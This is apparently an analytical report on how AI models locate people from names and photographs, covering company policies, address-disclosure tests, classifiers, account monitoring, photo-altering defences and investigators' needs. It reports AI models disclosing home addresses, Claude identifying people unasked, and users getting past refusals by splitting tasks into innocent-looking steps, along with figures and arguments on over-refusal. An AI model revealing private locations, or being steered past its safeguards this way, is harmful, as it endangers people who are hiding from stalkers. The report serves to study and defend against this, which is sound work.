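Battlefield management was already on Anthropic's list of prohibited uses in 2023, yet in 2026 the US military was using Claude inside its targeting platform, Maven. Anthropic's public policy allows for this. The company may sign contracts with some government customers that adapt the limits to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. It doesn't publish a test for adequacy, so outsiders can't predict which governments would qualify.

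OpenAI also decides case by case, considering who the partner is, what they want to do, what safeguards apply and what they promise. Even approved customers may not use its models for mass domestic surveillance, and they must preserve human judgement in decisions about the use of force. A search for one foreign general would not obviously break either condition.

Since 20 November, police officers have also needed OpenAI's approval to use ChatGPT in an investigation. The previous version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, which the data company Databricks reproduced in its documentation, required approval for national security and intelligence work but did not mention law enforcement in that clause.

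It isn't clear how such an exception would work inside the model. Under the Model Spec, the privacy rule is a root rule, which nobody can override by instructing the model. The model could therefore refuse an agency that has permission to compile files on suspects, just as it would refuse anyone else. OpenAI would presumably have to give the agency a differently trained model, or accept that the model would refuse some of the work OpenAI had approved.

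These approvals work only if government users identify themselves. The Chinese state security bureau that asked Claude for the route of the march in Vancouver asked the same question as anyone hoping to join it would. Anthropic's rules forbid the bureau's use because of its purpose, and OpenAI's would forbid it because of who was asking, but the question alone doesn't show who is asking or why.

Anthropic's surveillance rules exempt journalism, but the exemption is partly circular because it doesn't cover purposes that the same section prohibits. One prohibited purpose is tracking a person without consent by analysing data already collected. A reporter who uses old videos to trace the movements of an officer suspected of ordering a massacre is doing this, since the officer will not consent.

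Anthropic probably doesn't want to close that reporter's account. But its policy lists verification programmes through which vetted users in cybersecurity and life sciences can apply for looser safeguards, and it lists none for people who investigate war crimes. A human rights group therefore has to guess how the company would interpret the exemption, or word its requests so that they don't look like tracking. Disguising requests is bad for everyone, because it makes honest investigators act as if they had something to hide.

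### Who is responsible for an agent?

Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do, including through browsers and other tools. In 2025 it announced a help page that supplements the policy with examples of prohibited behaviour by agents. If someone tells an agent to find a woman's new address, it makes sense to hold that person responsible for every search the agent runs.

Making users responsible for the agent's behavior makes less sense if the agent identifies people without being asked, as Claude 4.5 usually did in the experiment by Ko, Jeong and colleagues. A hospital analyst who asked for a summary of trends could end up with a patient's name, and under the policy the analyst would be responsible for preventing that. But the analyst may not know this can happen, and Anthropic can change the model's behavior.

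OpenAI's approach has an advantage here because the Model Spec assigns the duty to the model. However, its privacy rule is about responding to requests for private information. To cover a model that volunteers someone's identity unasked, the rule would also have to apply to what the model looks for.

### How Grok handled 33 names

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that public rules give people something concrete to examine and question. Researchers can also test whether models follow them. The Model Spec acknowledges that OpenAI's released models don't yet fully follow it, so a written rule is at best a prediction of what a model will do.

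The best-known test of whether a chatbot will reveal addresses concerned xAI's Grok. In December 2025, the technology site Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 private people and looked at what came back:

| Answer | Names | Share of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Current home address | 10 | 30% |
| Outdated home address | 7 | 21% |
| Workplace | 4 | 12% |
| Outright refusal | 1 | 3% |

Grok gave a current or former home address for 17 people, just over half the sample. The sample is small, so the true rate of current addresses for similar names could plausibly be from about 17% to 47%. Even a rate of about 17% would be useful to a stalker. A chatbot also replies in seconds, while Amy Boyer's killer had to wait weeks for her work address.

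All 17 home addresses would count as failures under OpenAI's rule, because the model should not answer such a request whether or not the address is current. The outdated addresses could also endanger other people, since someone else probably lives there now and an angry visitor may not believe that the person he wants has moved.

The four workplaces are harder to judge. Under the Model Spec, a model may give out estate agents' contact details, for example, because the agents advertise them. Many employers, including Irena's, publish staff names for similar reasons. But Boyer's killer shot her as she left work, so revealing where someone with a stalker works can be as dangerous as revealing where they live. A model given only a name cannot determine whether that person has a stalker.

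The figures describe Grok as it was a year ago, and xAI has since released newer versions. Still, a publicly available chatbot refused only one of 33 requests of a kind that OpenAI's rules prohibit completely. Sherman tested four other chatbots without giving them a name to look up, so that test doesn't show that they would have done better with Futurism's list.

### How precise should the answer be?

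A model given a photograph can give the address, withhold it, or give a vaguer answer such as the country or city, whereas a name allows only the first two options. Researchers have therefore used photographs to test whether models choose a suitable level of detail.

GPTGeoChat, a 2024 collection of conversations, was an early attempt to test whether a model could enforce limits on revealing locations. People asked a model where photographs had been taken, and annotators marked how precise a location each reply gave away. Researchers could then check whether a second model, acting as a moderator, flagged conversations that went beyond a chosen limit, such as the name of the city. Because the privacy limit is chosen in advance, a city-level one would protect a private flat but also prevent the model from naming the Eiffel Tower.

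VLM-GeoPrivacy, which Yang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, draws on contextual integrity, the idea that what is proper to share depends on the context. People labelled real images with the level of location detail that seemed proper given what each one showed, and the researchers compared the answers of 14 vision-language models with these labels. The models were good at working out where the pictures had been taken, but they often disclosed too much in sensitive settings.

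A model that is good at geolocation but poor at judging when to use it becomes more dangerous as its accuracy improves. An overly precise answer does little harm if it is wrong by 400 km. The best current models place about a quarter of outdoor photographs within a kilometre, so poor judgement about disclosure can now reveal many more people's homes.

The labels are a limited measure of harm because they record what seems proper to people who see only the picture. A photograph of a crowd has the same label whether it comes from a marcher sorting her own albums or from the police force that wants to arrest her, so a model could match every label and still help the police.

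The cause of the failures is also uncertain. A model may not recognise that a scene is sensitive, or it may recognise this and answer anyway. In their work on steering, Chen, Cheng and colleagues could recover the right level of detail from a model's internal activity even when its answer was too precise, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. If so, further training could fix many of these mistakes even if the model got no better at reading pictures.

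It is also hard to say which level of detail is safe, because a vague answer protects people only if the searcher already knows what it reveals. An answer that names only Irena's city protects her well from an enemy officer, who already knows the city. But if she has moved across the country to escape her husband, the city is what he needs to find out. He can then look for new accounts that post from there, or ask around in the few places where someone with her job could work.

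### What users got past refusals

The companies' own reports add some evidence from real misuse. Claude helped the unit in Qom and its counterpart with much of their profiling software, although it refused to profile people directly. It also refused the Chinese stability report at first, but complied after further prompting.

Claude seems to have refused most often when the wording made the purpose obvious. It was more likely to help when the task looked like translation, programming or office work. One would expect this if most training examples of harmful requests sound harmful. ChatGPT's handling of the requests about Li Ying fits the same pattern, since the only ones OpenAI reports it refusing were for insults.

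These cases can't show how often the models fail. Anthropic and OpenAI describe operations that went on long enough to be worth reporting, and don't publish how many similar requests their models refused on the first attempt. Someone who gave up after Claude refused once would not appear in a threat report. The cases do show that users often respond to a refusal by changing how they ask, so a single refusal is a poor measure of protection.

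### The cost of refusing too often

Judging whether a model refuses the right requests requires two rates. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it fulfils, and the over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests it declines. A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%. Futurism's test measured only harmful compliance, because a careful model should decline all of its prompts.

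Results on over-refusal vary widely. In the 2025 tests by Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, o4-mini gave no usable answer for 61% of the pictures, mostly because it refused, whereas the models in Bellingcat's October 2026 test rarely refused. The two tests used different models, pictures and instructions, so the difference doesn't establish that developers relaxed their models in between, though they may have.

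In Bellingcat's test, the models answered almost every question about 52 unpublished photographs. A journalist would be pleased with that result, but someone who had sent a private picture to a former partner would not. A test with only one kind of user can't distinguish a model that is properly helpful from one that answers regardless of privacy.

Over-refusal is difficult to avoid because dangerous requests are probably rare. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 10,000 questions about where photographs were taken, and ten come from people who want to hurt someone. The company adds a filter that blocks nine of those ten, but also 5% of the harmless questions, or about 500. Roughly 98% of the blocked questions are therefore harmless, and one dangerous question is still answered.

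A better filter would help, but less than it might seem. If the rate of wrongful refusals fell to 0.5%, the filter would still turn away about 50 harmless users while stopping nine dangerous ones. That could be justified, since most of the 50 would lose a few minutes and one of the nine might have killed somebody. It would be harder to justify if the 50 included an investigator trying to establish where a massacre took place.

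The Model Spec calls for a partial answer wherever possible, as in the Acme example, to reduce this drawback. Given a photograph, a model could name the region but decline to give a more precise location. A test would mark this response down if it counted every incomplete answer as a refusal, or every answer as compliance. VLM-GeoPrivacy's graded labels are therefore more informative than a simple count of refusals.

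### A street, or somebody's house

Suppose a user uploads a picture of a street with a church dome, a tram line and steep roofs, and asks where it is. A second user uploads the view from Irena's kitchen window, which shows the same dome, tram line and roofs. The model uses the same clues for both and gives nearly the same location. The second picture is dangerous because Irena lives behind that window and someone is looking for her, but the image shows neither fact.

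If the user asks for Irena's home address, he is asking for private information about a named person, and OpenAI's rule requires the model to decline. But he already knows her name, so he can leave it out and ask where a photograph was taken. If the model names a street, he can connect it to her himself and end up with the same information.

Some pictures contain signs that a request may be harmful. A window frame suggests that the photographer was indoors, a screenshot may show an account name, and a child's face or a bedroom should make a model more careful. But these signs are also common in innocent requests. People photograph the view from hotel rooms, buyers ask about houses they have seen advertised, and families look for the street where a grandparent grew up. A model that declined every picture of a home would refuse these requests too.

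A name in the request is not a reliable warning either. A courier with a blurred delivery photo might ask whether it shows Irena's building, and an insurer might ask about damage to a named customer's house. The most dangerous users have little reason to mention whom they are looking for. A model that is cautious only when a request includes a name will therefore tend to hinder users like the courier while helping a stalker who leaves the name out.

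Earlier messages can reveal a user's purpose when the photograph doesn't. If a man spends an hour describing how his wife left him, then uploads a photograph of snow on some rooftops and asks where it was taken, a model has good reason to decline. If he starts a new conversation, the model receives only the same photograph and short question it would get from Irena's cousin, a fact-checker or a tourist who has forgotten where she stayed.

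## What works when a single request looks harmless?

AI companies can monitor activity across a whole account instead of judging one message, and people can remove location clues before they post. Both can stop searches that a model wouldn't refuse, but company safeguards have worked unevenly and apply only to models the company runs itself.

A search for one person can consist of questions that each look innocent. A tourist might ask where someone took a photograph like Irena's, a driver might ask which streets the fair closes, and a contractor might ask who supervises the substation. An enemy officer could ask all three, and a model that judges each question separately has no good reason to decline any of them.

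Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" against the Chinese police and security offices that used Claude to watch dissidents. It found a similar weakness when an Iranian user built spyware to target people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious direct requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when each request covered a smaller piece of the work. A high refusal rate on direct requests is therefore weak evidence that a model would stop a user who works in small steps.

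### Checking requests and answers

A classifier is a separate program that scans what the user sends or the model writes for signs of misuse, and can block an exchange or pass it to a human reviewer. After finding that people had used Claude to develop weapons, Anthropic added classifiers for such requests. Anthropic expects mistakes because the same engineering has civilian uses, but thinks an imperfect classifier is better than none. Searches for people are probably harder to classify, since a question about a street looks like many ordinary questions.

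Checking the answer as well as the request can catch some harmful replies that checking the request alone would miss. If a reply contains a private person's home address, the wording of the question hardly matters. A classifier that checks answers could also catch a model that identifies someone without being asked, as Claude 4.5 did in the experiment by Ko, Jeong and colleagues.

A reply can reveal a location without naming it. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied refusals by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to locate a photograph. More than 94% of the refusals still described the location clues in detail and left out only the final answer. A description of a dome and a tram line might be enough for someone who knows the region to identify the place. A classifier that checked only for addresses and coordinates would miss that description.

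### Giving a coarser answer

A model can also name the city and leave out the street. Chen and colleagues, who steer models towards a suitable level of detail, use three levels:

- no location, or one vaguer than the country
- the country or city
- a named site, an address or coordinates.

The phrasing of the request doesn't change the level, which should make the limit harder to avoid by rewording a question.

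However, the limit applies to each picture separately. Ten answers about ten of Irena's photographs could each name only a city, as the limit allows, and together show that she spends every other weekend in the same town.

### Limiting what an agent can look up

An agent's developer can check each web search before the agent runs it. A service could, for example, stop its agent from opening people-search sites or delete home addresses from the pages the agent reads. This would block a step that the agent often can't replace with inference, because reasoning about old posts won't reliably produce a current house number.

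The search filter in Anthropic's test on old tweets was a simple version of such a check, but it was meant to stop cheating, and it let through the searches for a grandmother's surname. A stricter filter might have blocked those searches, but it would also block people researching their own families.

If Anthropic is right that its restrictions lowered the models' scores, limits on search protect people. But those limits cover only the developer's own tools, so a user can still open a people-search site in a browser and paste the result into the conversation.

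### Looking for patterns across an account

Account-level detection means spotting misuse from the pattern of an account's activity. In an invented example, a chatbot has a million users, and in one month 1% ask where a photograph was taken, 1% ask about street closures and 1% ask who works at a company. Blocking any one of these questions would affect 10,000 people. If asking one question made a user no more or less likely to ask the others, only about one user would ask all three.

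The three questions are related in practice, since someone moving to a new town for a job might ask them all in an afternoon. The combination justifies a closer look but not an automatic ban.

This approach can catch a surveillance tool early in its development. Anthropic found the account building a social media profiling product while the product was still a pilot. It connects the product to the surveillance company S2T, and saw no evidence that the later stages had been used on real targets before the ban.

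However, a single account may show too little. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian freelancers who wrote software for a drone swarm, and eight of those accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. In Bangladesh, one person producing fake news rotated through 29 accounts. Anthropic banned the user but expected them to return, so it also built detection around their behaviour.

A ban also can't undo work the model has already finished. Mali's surveillance platform kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it, and the weapons cell in Yemen had already built simulation software that didn't need Claude. Bans probably do more against someone who needs fresh answers, such as people's current locations, because old locations become less useful as people move.

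Account-level detection itself reduces users' privacy, because the company has to keep their conversations and compare them. A woman planning to leave a violent husband, for example, may have good reason to want her conversations deleted.

### Sharing warnings

Because users can spread their questions across several chatbots, companies share indicators (traces such as web domains, server addresses and account names). OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its platform, and the resulting investigation led Anthropic to a Kenyan account mass-producing political posts.

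Propaganda and hacking leave many such traces because they need websites, servers or fake accounts, but a private search for one person may leave none. Companies could share the conversations themselves, but this would expose the people named in them, and a mistaken warning could lock an innocent user out of several services at once.

### Verifying professionals

A company can also ask some users to prove who they are and relax its limits for those who do. A war crimes investigator could then get a precise answer that an anonymous user could not. The company checks the user's identity and stated purpose, which a single message does not show.

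Identity is easier to verify than purpose. The Chinese state security bureau could have proved that it was a government agency, so a company would also have to decide which employers to trust and check later that the work matched the stated purpose.

Verified accounts would also attract thieves. Anthropic reports that suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole codes that gave a company's software access to AI models. The attacker used one stolen code for about three weeks. If that code had belonged to a verified investigator, the attacker would also have had the investigator's looser limits.

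### What open-weight models change

Every safeguard described so far depends on a company controlling the user's access to the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account to ban and can switch off any classifier. The model may be trained to refuse some requests, but the user can retrain it to comply. A hosting company that rents out access can add its own checks, though a determined customer can go elsewhere.

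When a closed model refuses a request, a capable user can turn to the best open model and loses only the difference in ability between the two. In Anthropic's photograph test, the closed model Mythos Preview placed only about 70 more pictures per 1,000 within a kilometre of the correct location than the open model Kimi K3 did. Anthropic warns that the gap "should not be mistaken for safety" and expects it to close. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in stressing the dangers of open ones, but its test results support the warning.

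Refusals still matter for people who won't run their own model. Large open-weight models need expensive computers or a rented service, and a jealous husband is more likely to use the chatbot already on his phone. An intelligence service can afford the computers, and some state-linked users already use both company-hosted models and ones they run themselves. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude for electronic warfare software, for instance, also ran a model on an internal network. If a company pushes such users away, it can no longer see what they are doing.

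### Changing the photograph before posting it

Researchers have developed ways to alter a photograph before it is shared so that it looks normal to people but misleads models about where it was taken. Unlike safeguards applied by a model's operator, this protection doesn't depend on who runs the model.

*GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes small changes to a picture's pixels. It has a model describe the picture without mentioning anything geographic, then treats what the description leaves out as the geographic part and weakens it. It focuses especially on objects that reveal a place, such as a television tower. No colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 255.

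GPT-4o located 7.3% of 1,602 Street View scenes to within a kilometre without GeoShield and 1.1% with it. GeoShield was less effective against Gemini 2.5, whose share fell from 8.7% to 4.7%.

Wang and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of image generator that builds pictures by removing noise in steps. Their program reconstructs the photograph and shifts it slightly towards a false location at each step, guided by a model that matches pictures to coordinates. It is also designed to keep edges and textures close to the original. They compared the two methods on everyday photographs of people in private spaces.

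| Model | Original within 1 km | With GeoShield | With the diffusion method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% | 10.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 17.1% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 14.9% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The diffusion method raised GPT-5's median location error from 5.8 km to 53.7 km, but raised Gemini's only from 18.1 km to 26.4 km. The altered photographs often still revealed the city. GPT-5 placed a third of them within 25 km of where they were taken, and Gemini placed nearly half. Altering photographs this way, like limiting answers to the city, does little to protect someone hiding in a new city.

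The loss of image quality seems small. Three expert raters gave the diffusion pictures more than 4.85 out of 5 both for looking natural and for resembling the originals. The diffusion method does blur small text, while GeoShield and other pixel-level methods leave visible flaws, especially in backgrounds.

The diffusion method's larger drawback is that it is slow. It took about 122 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card, compared with 38 seconds for GeoShield. To use this method, a platform that received a million photographs a day would need about 1,400 such cards running constantly.

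The protection weakened in some of the harder tests, which Wang and colleagues ran on a subset of the photographs:

- **Ordinary resizing and compression.** The typical error grew, which they count as a success. But Claude Opus 4.5 went from placing none of the altered pictures within a kilometre to placing 10%, and those near-exact answers are the dangerous ones.
- **Software that removes such alterations.** Claude placed 13% of the cleaned pictures within a kilometre, compared with 20% of the unaltered ones.
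- **Three photographs from the same post.** Claude located 11% of the protected sets within a kilometre, compared with 25% of the unprotected sets.

Wang and colleagues also offer a stronger option that repaints parts of the picture, such as houses and trees, to hide the region or country. When they used it to hide the country, the models still named the right country for 50% to 85% of the pictures where they gave an answer.

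A simpler defence is to ask the model not to answer. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested four defences against ordinary models and an agent with image search. A visible watermark saying that geolocation was not allowed worked very well, because both the models and the agent held back from answering. The other three defences worked less well against the agent than against the ordinary models. But the watermark works only if the model obeys it, so it has the same weakness as a refusal.

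The protection from altering a photograph also weakens as models improve. GeoShield did well against GPT-4o in 2025 but barely affected Claude Opus 4.5, and a picture posted today will still be online when better models arrive. A person can recognise the church dome in an altered picture as easily as in the original. Irena can also protect only the pictures she uploads herself, not the ones her sister posts.

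### Taking addresses off the market

Altering photographs doesn't stop a data broker from selling someone's address. In California, the Delete Act requires companies that acted as brokers in the previous year to register by 31 January. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, explains in its advisory *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) that brokers must disclose whether they collect precise locations, and whether they shared data in the past year with law enforcement, developers of generative AI, or foreign actors from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Incorrect information costs a broker $200 for each day it stays in the registry, even if the mistake was honest. CalPrivacy has already found brokers filing incorrect entries.

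Since January 2026, brokers have also had to open an account with the state's deletion platform, DROP. The Markup's *How Californians can use a new state website* (2026) describes how a resident can reach hundreds of brokers by filling in a few forms. In *California's Privacy Delete Button*, the lawyer Mitch Jackson (2026) counts more than 600 brokers and says the request takes effect again every 45 days, which matters because a broker could otherwise collect the same address again. By Jackson's count, more than 300,000 people signed up in the first five months, less than 1% of the state's population.

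The regulator has begun to punish companies outside California too. It settled with an Iowa broker that had allegedly failed to register and demanded unnecessary information from people opting out, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*. A Virginia broker accused of registering late agreed to pay $36,400 and honour deletion requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. The fine equals 182 days at $200 a day, which a large broker could easily afford.

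The law protects only Californians, so it wouldn't help an engineer in a country at war. It also doesn't remove property and court records, or copies that brokers have already sold. It should help most when someone deletes her records before she moves, because the copies already sold then show only her old address.

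## Who has a good reason to find someone, and what does refusing cost them?

Most legitimate searches are about the past. A war crimes investigator wants to know where a missile landed, and a reporter wants to know where a video comes from, so a model can often help them without revealing where anyone is now. Rescuers, police looking for abducted children, and families of missing people are harder to help safely, because they may need the same current address that a stalker wants.

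### What each searcher needs

| Searcher | Typical question | Time | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes investigator | Where did this strike land, and who fired? | Past | A building or closer |
| Reporter | Does this video come from where the caption claims? | Past | Often only a city |
| Family of a missing person | Where did anyone last see him, and where is he now? | Past, then present | A city at first, later a building |
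| Rescuer | Where is she trapped? | Live | A building or closer |
| Police seeking an abducted child | Which house is this room in? | Live or very recent | An address |
| Someone checking her own exposure | What could a stranger learn from my posts? | Any | None, because she knows where she lives |

War crimes investigators often need more precision than a model can give. *Out of Control*, a study by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, examines a missile attack on the town of Zlatopil. If the target was an alleged military gathering, the missile missed it by 800 metres and struck after the people had left. Otherwise, the target was a nearby café, where Truth Hounds could not substantiate any such gathering. A location guess accurate only to a kilometre would not have revealed the 800-metre miss. Truth Hounds judged one of the four attacks it studied to be a war crime and found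 the evidence on the other three insufficient so far.

Rescuers need to know where someone is now, but a photograph is rarely the best way to find out. Someone trapped under a building who can send a picture can usually send coordinates too, and a phone network can often locate a phone that is switched on.

Families are the hardest to help safely. Suppose Irena disappears, and her sister uploads the last photograph Irena sent and asks a chatbot where she took it. If Irena had left a violent husband, he could upload the same photograph and tell the same story. The chatbot has no way to ask Irena whether she wants contact, whereas a tracing service can find a missing adult, ask her, and pass on only her answer.

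### How investigators traced the Minab missile

The strike on the school in Minab shows how geolocation can help establish who was responsible for an attack. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and had shut down the internet, so outside investigators could not visit the site or easily reach witnesses, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). On 7 March 2026, a week after the strike, President Trump blamed Iran.

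The best evidence was a short video released by Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency. Iran had an obvious interest in blaming the United States, so Bellingcat had to check the video before relying on it. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026), in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*, describe how the team did this:

1. They compared trees, buildings, walls, power poles and cables in the video with satellite images, by hand. This confirmed that the camera had pointed towards the school.
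2. They used shadows to work out the time of day and compared it with the reported time of the strikes.
3. They looked for signs of editing or AI generation, and found none.
4. They identified the missile as a Tomahawk. The United States was the only country fighting in the war that had any.

The location mattered because it put an American weapon beside the school at about the right time, but it would not have shown on its own who fired.

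Journalists at NPR, the US public radio network, also matched the sign at the entrance to a clinic in the compound. They noted that AI-generated war videos rarely contain details of a specific place unless the place is well known, according to GBH's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026). That test will probably become less reliable as video generators improve.

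The video shows a missile striking next to the school and smoke already rising from the school's vicinity, but it doesn't show the school being hit. Bellingcat concluded that the school was probably struck in the same attack. The New York Times later found a US Defense Department code on missile fragments photographed near the school. Those images came from Iran's state broadcaster, so they would have been weaker evidence on their own.

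On 10 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that open source was "not the place to determine" what had happened. The next day, The New York Times reported that the military itself had preliminarily found the US responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) used the reported findings to argue that US forces had failed to take all feasible precautions.

The government was much slower to answer publicly. In October, the Pentagon was still withholding its report and planned to keep withholding it until after the November elections, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

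Open sources could not show why the mistake happened. A US official told Associated Press that as early as seven years before, one analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people who developed targets didn't know.

Bellingcat would have lost little if a model had refused to locate the video, because the team already knew which compound to check and did the matching by hand. A refusal to help identify the dead could have hindered Airwars more, since it spent months searching open sources to identify 157 of them. Such work can involve reading relatives' posts and putting names to children's faces, which a cautious model might well decline to do. There would be some reason for caution, because families in Minab feared retribution for speaking out.

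### The limits professionals accept

Under OHCHR's Berkeley Protocol, investigators should collect information only if they can state a purpose for it, need it for that purpose, and keep the collection proportionate to that purpose. The protocol generally recommends collecting items by hand rather than automatically in bulk, partly because investigators who collect in bulk may not know what sensitive material they hold. An AI agent that returns a hundred facts about one person would have trouble meeting these standards.

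The protocol also warns against collecting too little. Platforms delete violent footage and users remove their own posts, so evidence that nobody saves may be lost for good.

To verify their findings, investigators should test several explanations, ask colleagues to review the work and admit weaknesses in the data. If they use automated software, they must understand it, and they or its developer must be able to explain it in court. This is difficult with a model whose explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. A model can suggest where to look, but a court would probably want to see the matching features, such as poles and walls.

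The duty to protect people covers the accused as well as witnesses, survivors and investigators. An investigator who makes a mistake should correct it or report it to someone who can limit the harm. Persistently watching one person may require extra legal permission. The protocol also treats tracking a person of interest as intelligence work, separate from gathering evidence of a crime, so needing evidence doesn't by itself justify following a suspect's current movements.

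Investigators can often establish responsibility without finding anyone's home. In *Murder of civilians in Kharkiv region*, reporters at Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, traced drone footage to a Russian reconnaissance brigade by the bat and the number 96 on an emblem in the corner of the picture. The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, removed most links from its *Tracing the Russian units responsible for drone attacks in Kherson*, partly to protect privacy.

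Verified access would let an AI company ask in advance whether a user follows these rules.

### Using soldiers' posts to seek their arrest

The Hind Rajab Foundation, a Belgian organisation named after a six-year-old Palestinian girl killed in Gaza, files complaints against Israeli soldiers it accuses of war crimes. It relies mostly on social media footage and other open sources. It often acts when a soldier travels abroad, or files in a dual national's other country.

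The argument from accountability rests on universal jurisdiction, the principle that a national court may try certain grave crimes committed in another country. The foundation calls this an obligation, in a statement carried by Israel Hayom's *Israeli soldiers detained at Tomorrowland festival claims group targeting IDF personnel* (2025). Its founder, Dyab Abou Jahjah, calls pursuing individual soldiers "a more direct and effective strategy", according to L'Orient Today's *Belgium detains Israeli soldiers over alleged war crimes*. If a soldier's own country won't investigate him, a foreign prosecutor may be the victims' only chance of a hearing. There may also be little time to act. In January 2025, a Brazilian judge ordered police to investigate a visiting soldier, but he left the country before they could.

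The argument from soldiers' safety is that a complaint is only an accusation, yet it can put an uncharged soldier's name and current city in the news, where anyone seeking revenge can read them. A post showing that someone served in Gaza doesn't show that he committed a crime there. An Israeli journalist quoted in JNS's *IDF soldier visiting parents secretly extracted from Turkey* (2026) estimated that some 50,000 soldiers hold a second citizenship and could face similar threats. The soldier in the Turkey case was accused of serving in a foreign army, not of a war crime. Ynet's *This is the organization that hunts down IDF soldiers* describes another soldier who moved to a different country with some of his companions, although there was no warrant.

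By 19 August 2026, the Hind Rajab Foundation had filed complaints against at least 86 soldiers in at least 30 countries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hind Rajab Foundation targets IDF soldiers worldwide with no prosecutions*. Authorities had taken substantive action in 11 cases (13%), and no complaint had led to an indictment. In July 2025, Belgian authorities questioned two soldiers at the Tomorrowland music festival and referred their files to the International Criminal Court without charging them. Weak evidence or reluctant governments could explain the lack of indictments, and war crimes cases can also take decades.

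The two arguments conflict most when a complaint is public. A confidential complaint would still let a prosecutor stop a suspect before he left, without giving a potential attacker any information. But the foundation would lose publicity, which may be its only way to pressure a reluctant government. When the foundation filed a complaint against two more soldiers in November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Hind Rajab Foundation files complaint against two IDF soldiers in Spain* reported that the soldiers were visiting Barcelona.

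A model's refusal would probably do little to stop these complaints. The men at Tomorrowland had raised their brigade's flag at a public festival. A complaint also doesn't need to include a suspect's exact location, because once a prosecutor knows that the suspect is in the country, the police can use border and hotel records to find him.

### Raven, a police tool that recognises rooms

Police can now buy geolocation tools that go further than the chatbots in published tests. Graylark Technologies makes one called Raven, formerly GeoSpy, which some members of the public had wanted to use for stalking. Cox (2026) reported in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, for the technology site 404 Media, that Raven can match a photograph of a room to a particular property.

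Graylark's chief executive, Daniel Heinen, says Raven can locate interior pictures across millions of short-term rentals worldwide. In one demonstration, a user uploaded a photograph of a washing machine and dryer, chose a region to search and got a listing in Charlotte, North Carolina. Cox found the same property, described in the same words, on Airbnb. A bathroom picture led to a beach house in California listed on Vrbo, another rental site. In an older video, Raven traced a room to an address in San Francisco and displayed photographs identical to those on the property site Zillow.

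Unlike an ordinary reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture, Raven looks for distinctive features that also appear in other pictures of the same property, even those taken at a different time. A photograph taken inside Irena's flat could therefore reveal her address if a previous owner had advertised the flat online.

The tool's known buyers are the Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office, which had a version trained for its county. Heinen presents it as a way to help investigators of trafficking and exploitation, who may have a picture of a victim in an unidentified room. It could help a great deal in those cases.

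The demonstrations don't show how often Raven is wrong, since a company chooses which examples to publish. Many flats have the same kitchen units and bathroom tiles. In an invented example, a program compares a picture with two million properties and wrongly matches one in every 200,000. It would return about ten wrong addresses, along with the right one if that property is in the database. Limiting the search to a city with 20,000 listings would nearly always remove the false matches, but it would help only if the officer chose the right city.

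Heinen describes a match as a lead that investigators can "verify and pursue". Verification matters most before police enter a home. US police can generally look at a public property listing without a warrant, but except in an emergency, they usually need one to search a seized phone for photographs or to enter a house. A judge asked to approve a search would need to know how often the tool picks the wrong house and what else connects the suspect to the address. Even if the match is correct, the people in the photograph could have been guests who left months ago.

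### When refusal is costly

Refusing does little harm when the searcher has another good source. The Los Angeles police don't depend on a public chatbot to recognise a room, and rescuers can ask a phone company for help. A reporter who wants a minister's response can call the press office. Irena already knows where she lives, so to check her own exposure she only needs to know which clues in the picture reveal her location and how precisely a stranger could work it out.

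Refusals do more harm to small organisations with a lot of footage. If a human rights group has 5,000 videos and needs half an hour to work out by hand where each was filmed, the job takes 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of work for one person. Even a model that often misses by several kilometres could save much of that time, and Bellingcat's test of unpublished photographs suggests that the best models are already good enough to narrow a search. If the model refused 5% of the videos, locating those by hand would take 125 hours. Refusals would probably be more common for videos with bodies, weapons or frightened children, which are the ones the group most needs to examine.

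Police without a tool like Raven could lose valuable time if a model refused to help locate an abducted child from a picture of a room. Survivors of abuse can lose one of their few sources of advice if a model won't explain how someone might be tracking them.

Families may have the fewest alternatives. If a government has secretly detained someone, his parents can't ask the police to find him, because the police may be holding him. A few seconds of video from a prison yard might be their only lead, and they probably don't have the training to work out where it was filmed or the credentials to get verified access.

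## Which refusals can be defended?

A refusal is easiest to defend when the answer would reveal a private or protected place, is precise enough for someone to go there, and is probably still true. It is much harder to defend when the event is over, or when the person being sought has announced where they will be. People who agree on all the facts still disagree about some requests in between, such as one from a missing man's parents.

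A model has to give much the same reply to everyone who sends the same message in the same context. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 users had sent the message and choosing the best response to all of them. The model should decline some requests even if only one user in a million would cause harm, but it can fulfil others even if most users mean ill, because those users could do little damage.

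### Five features of a request

| Feature | Safer | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
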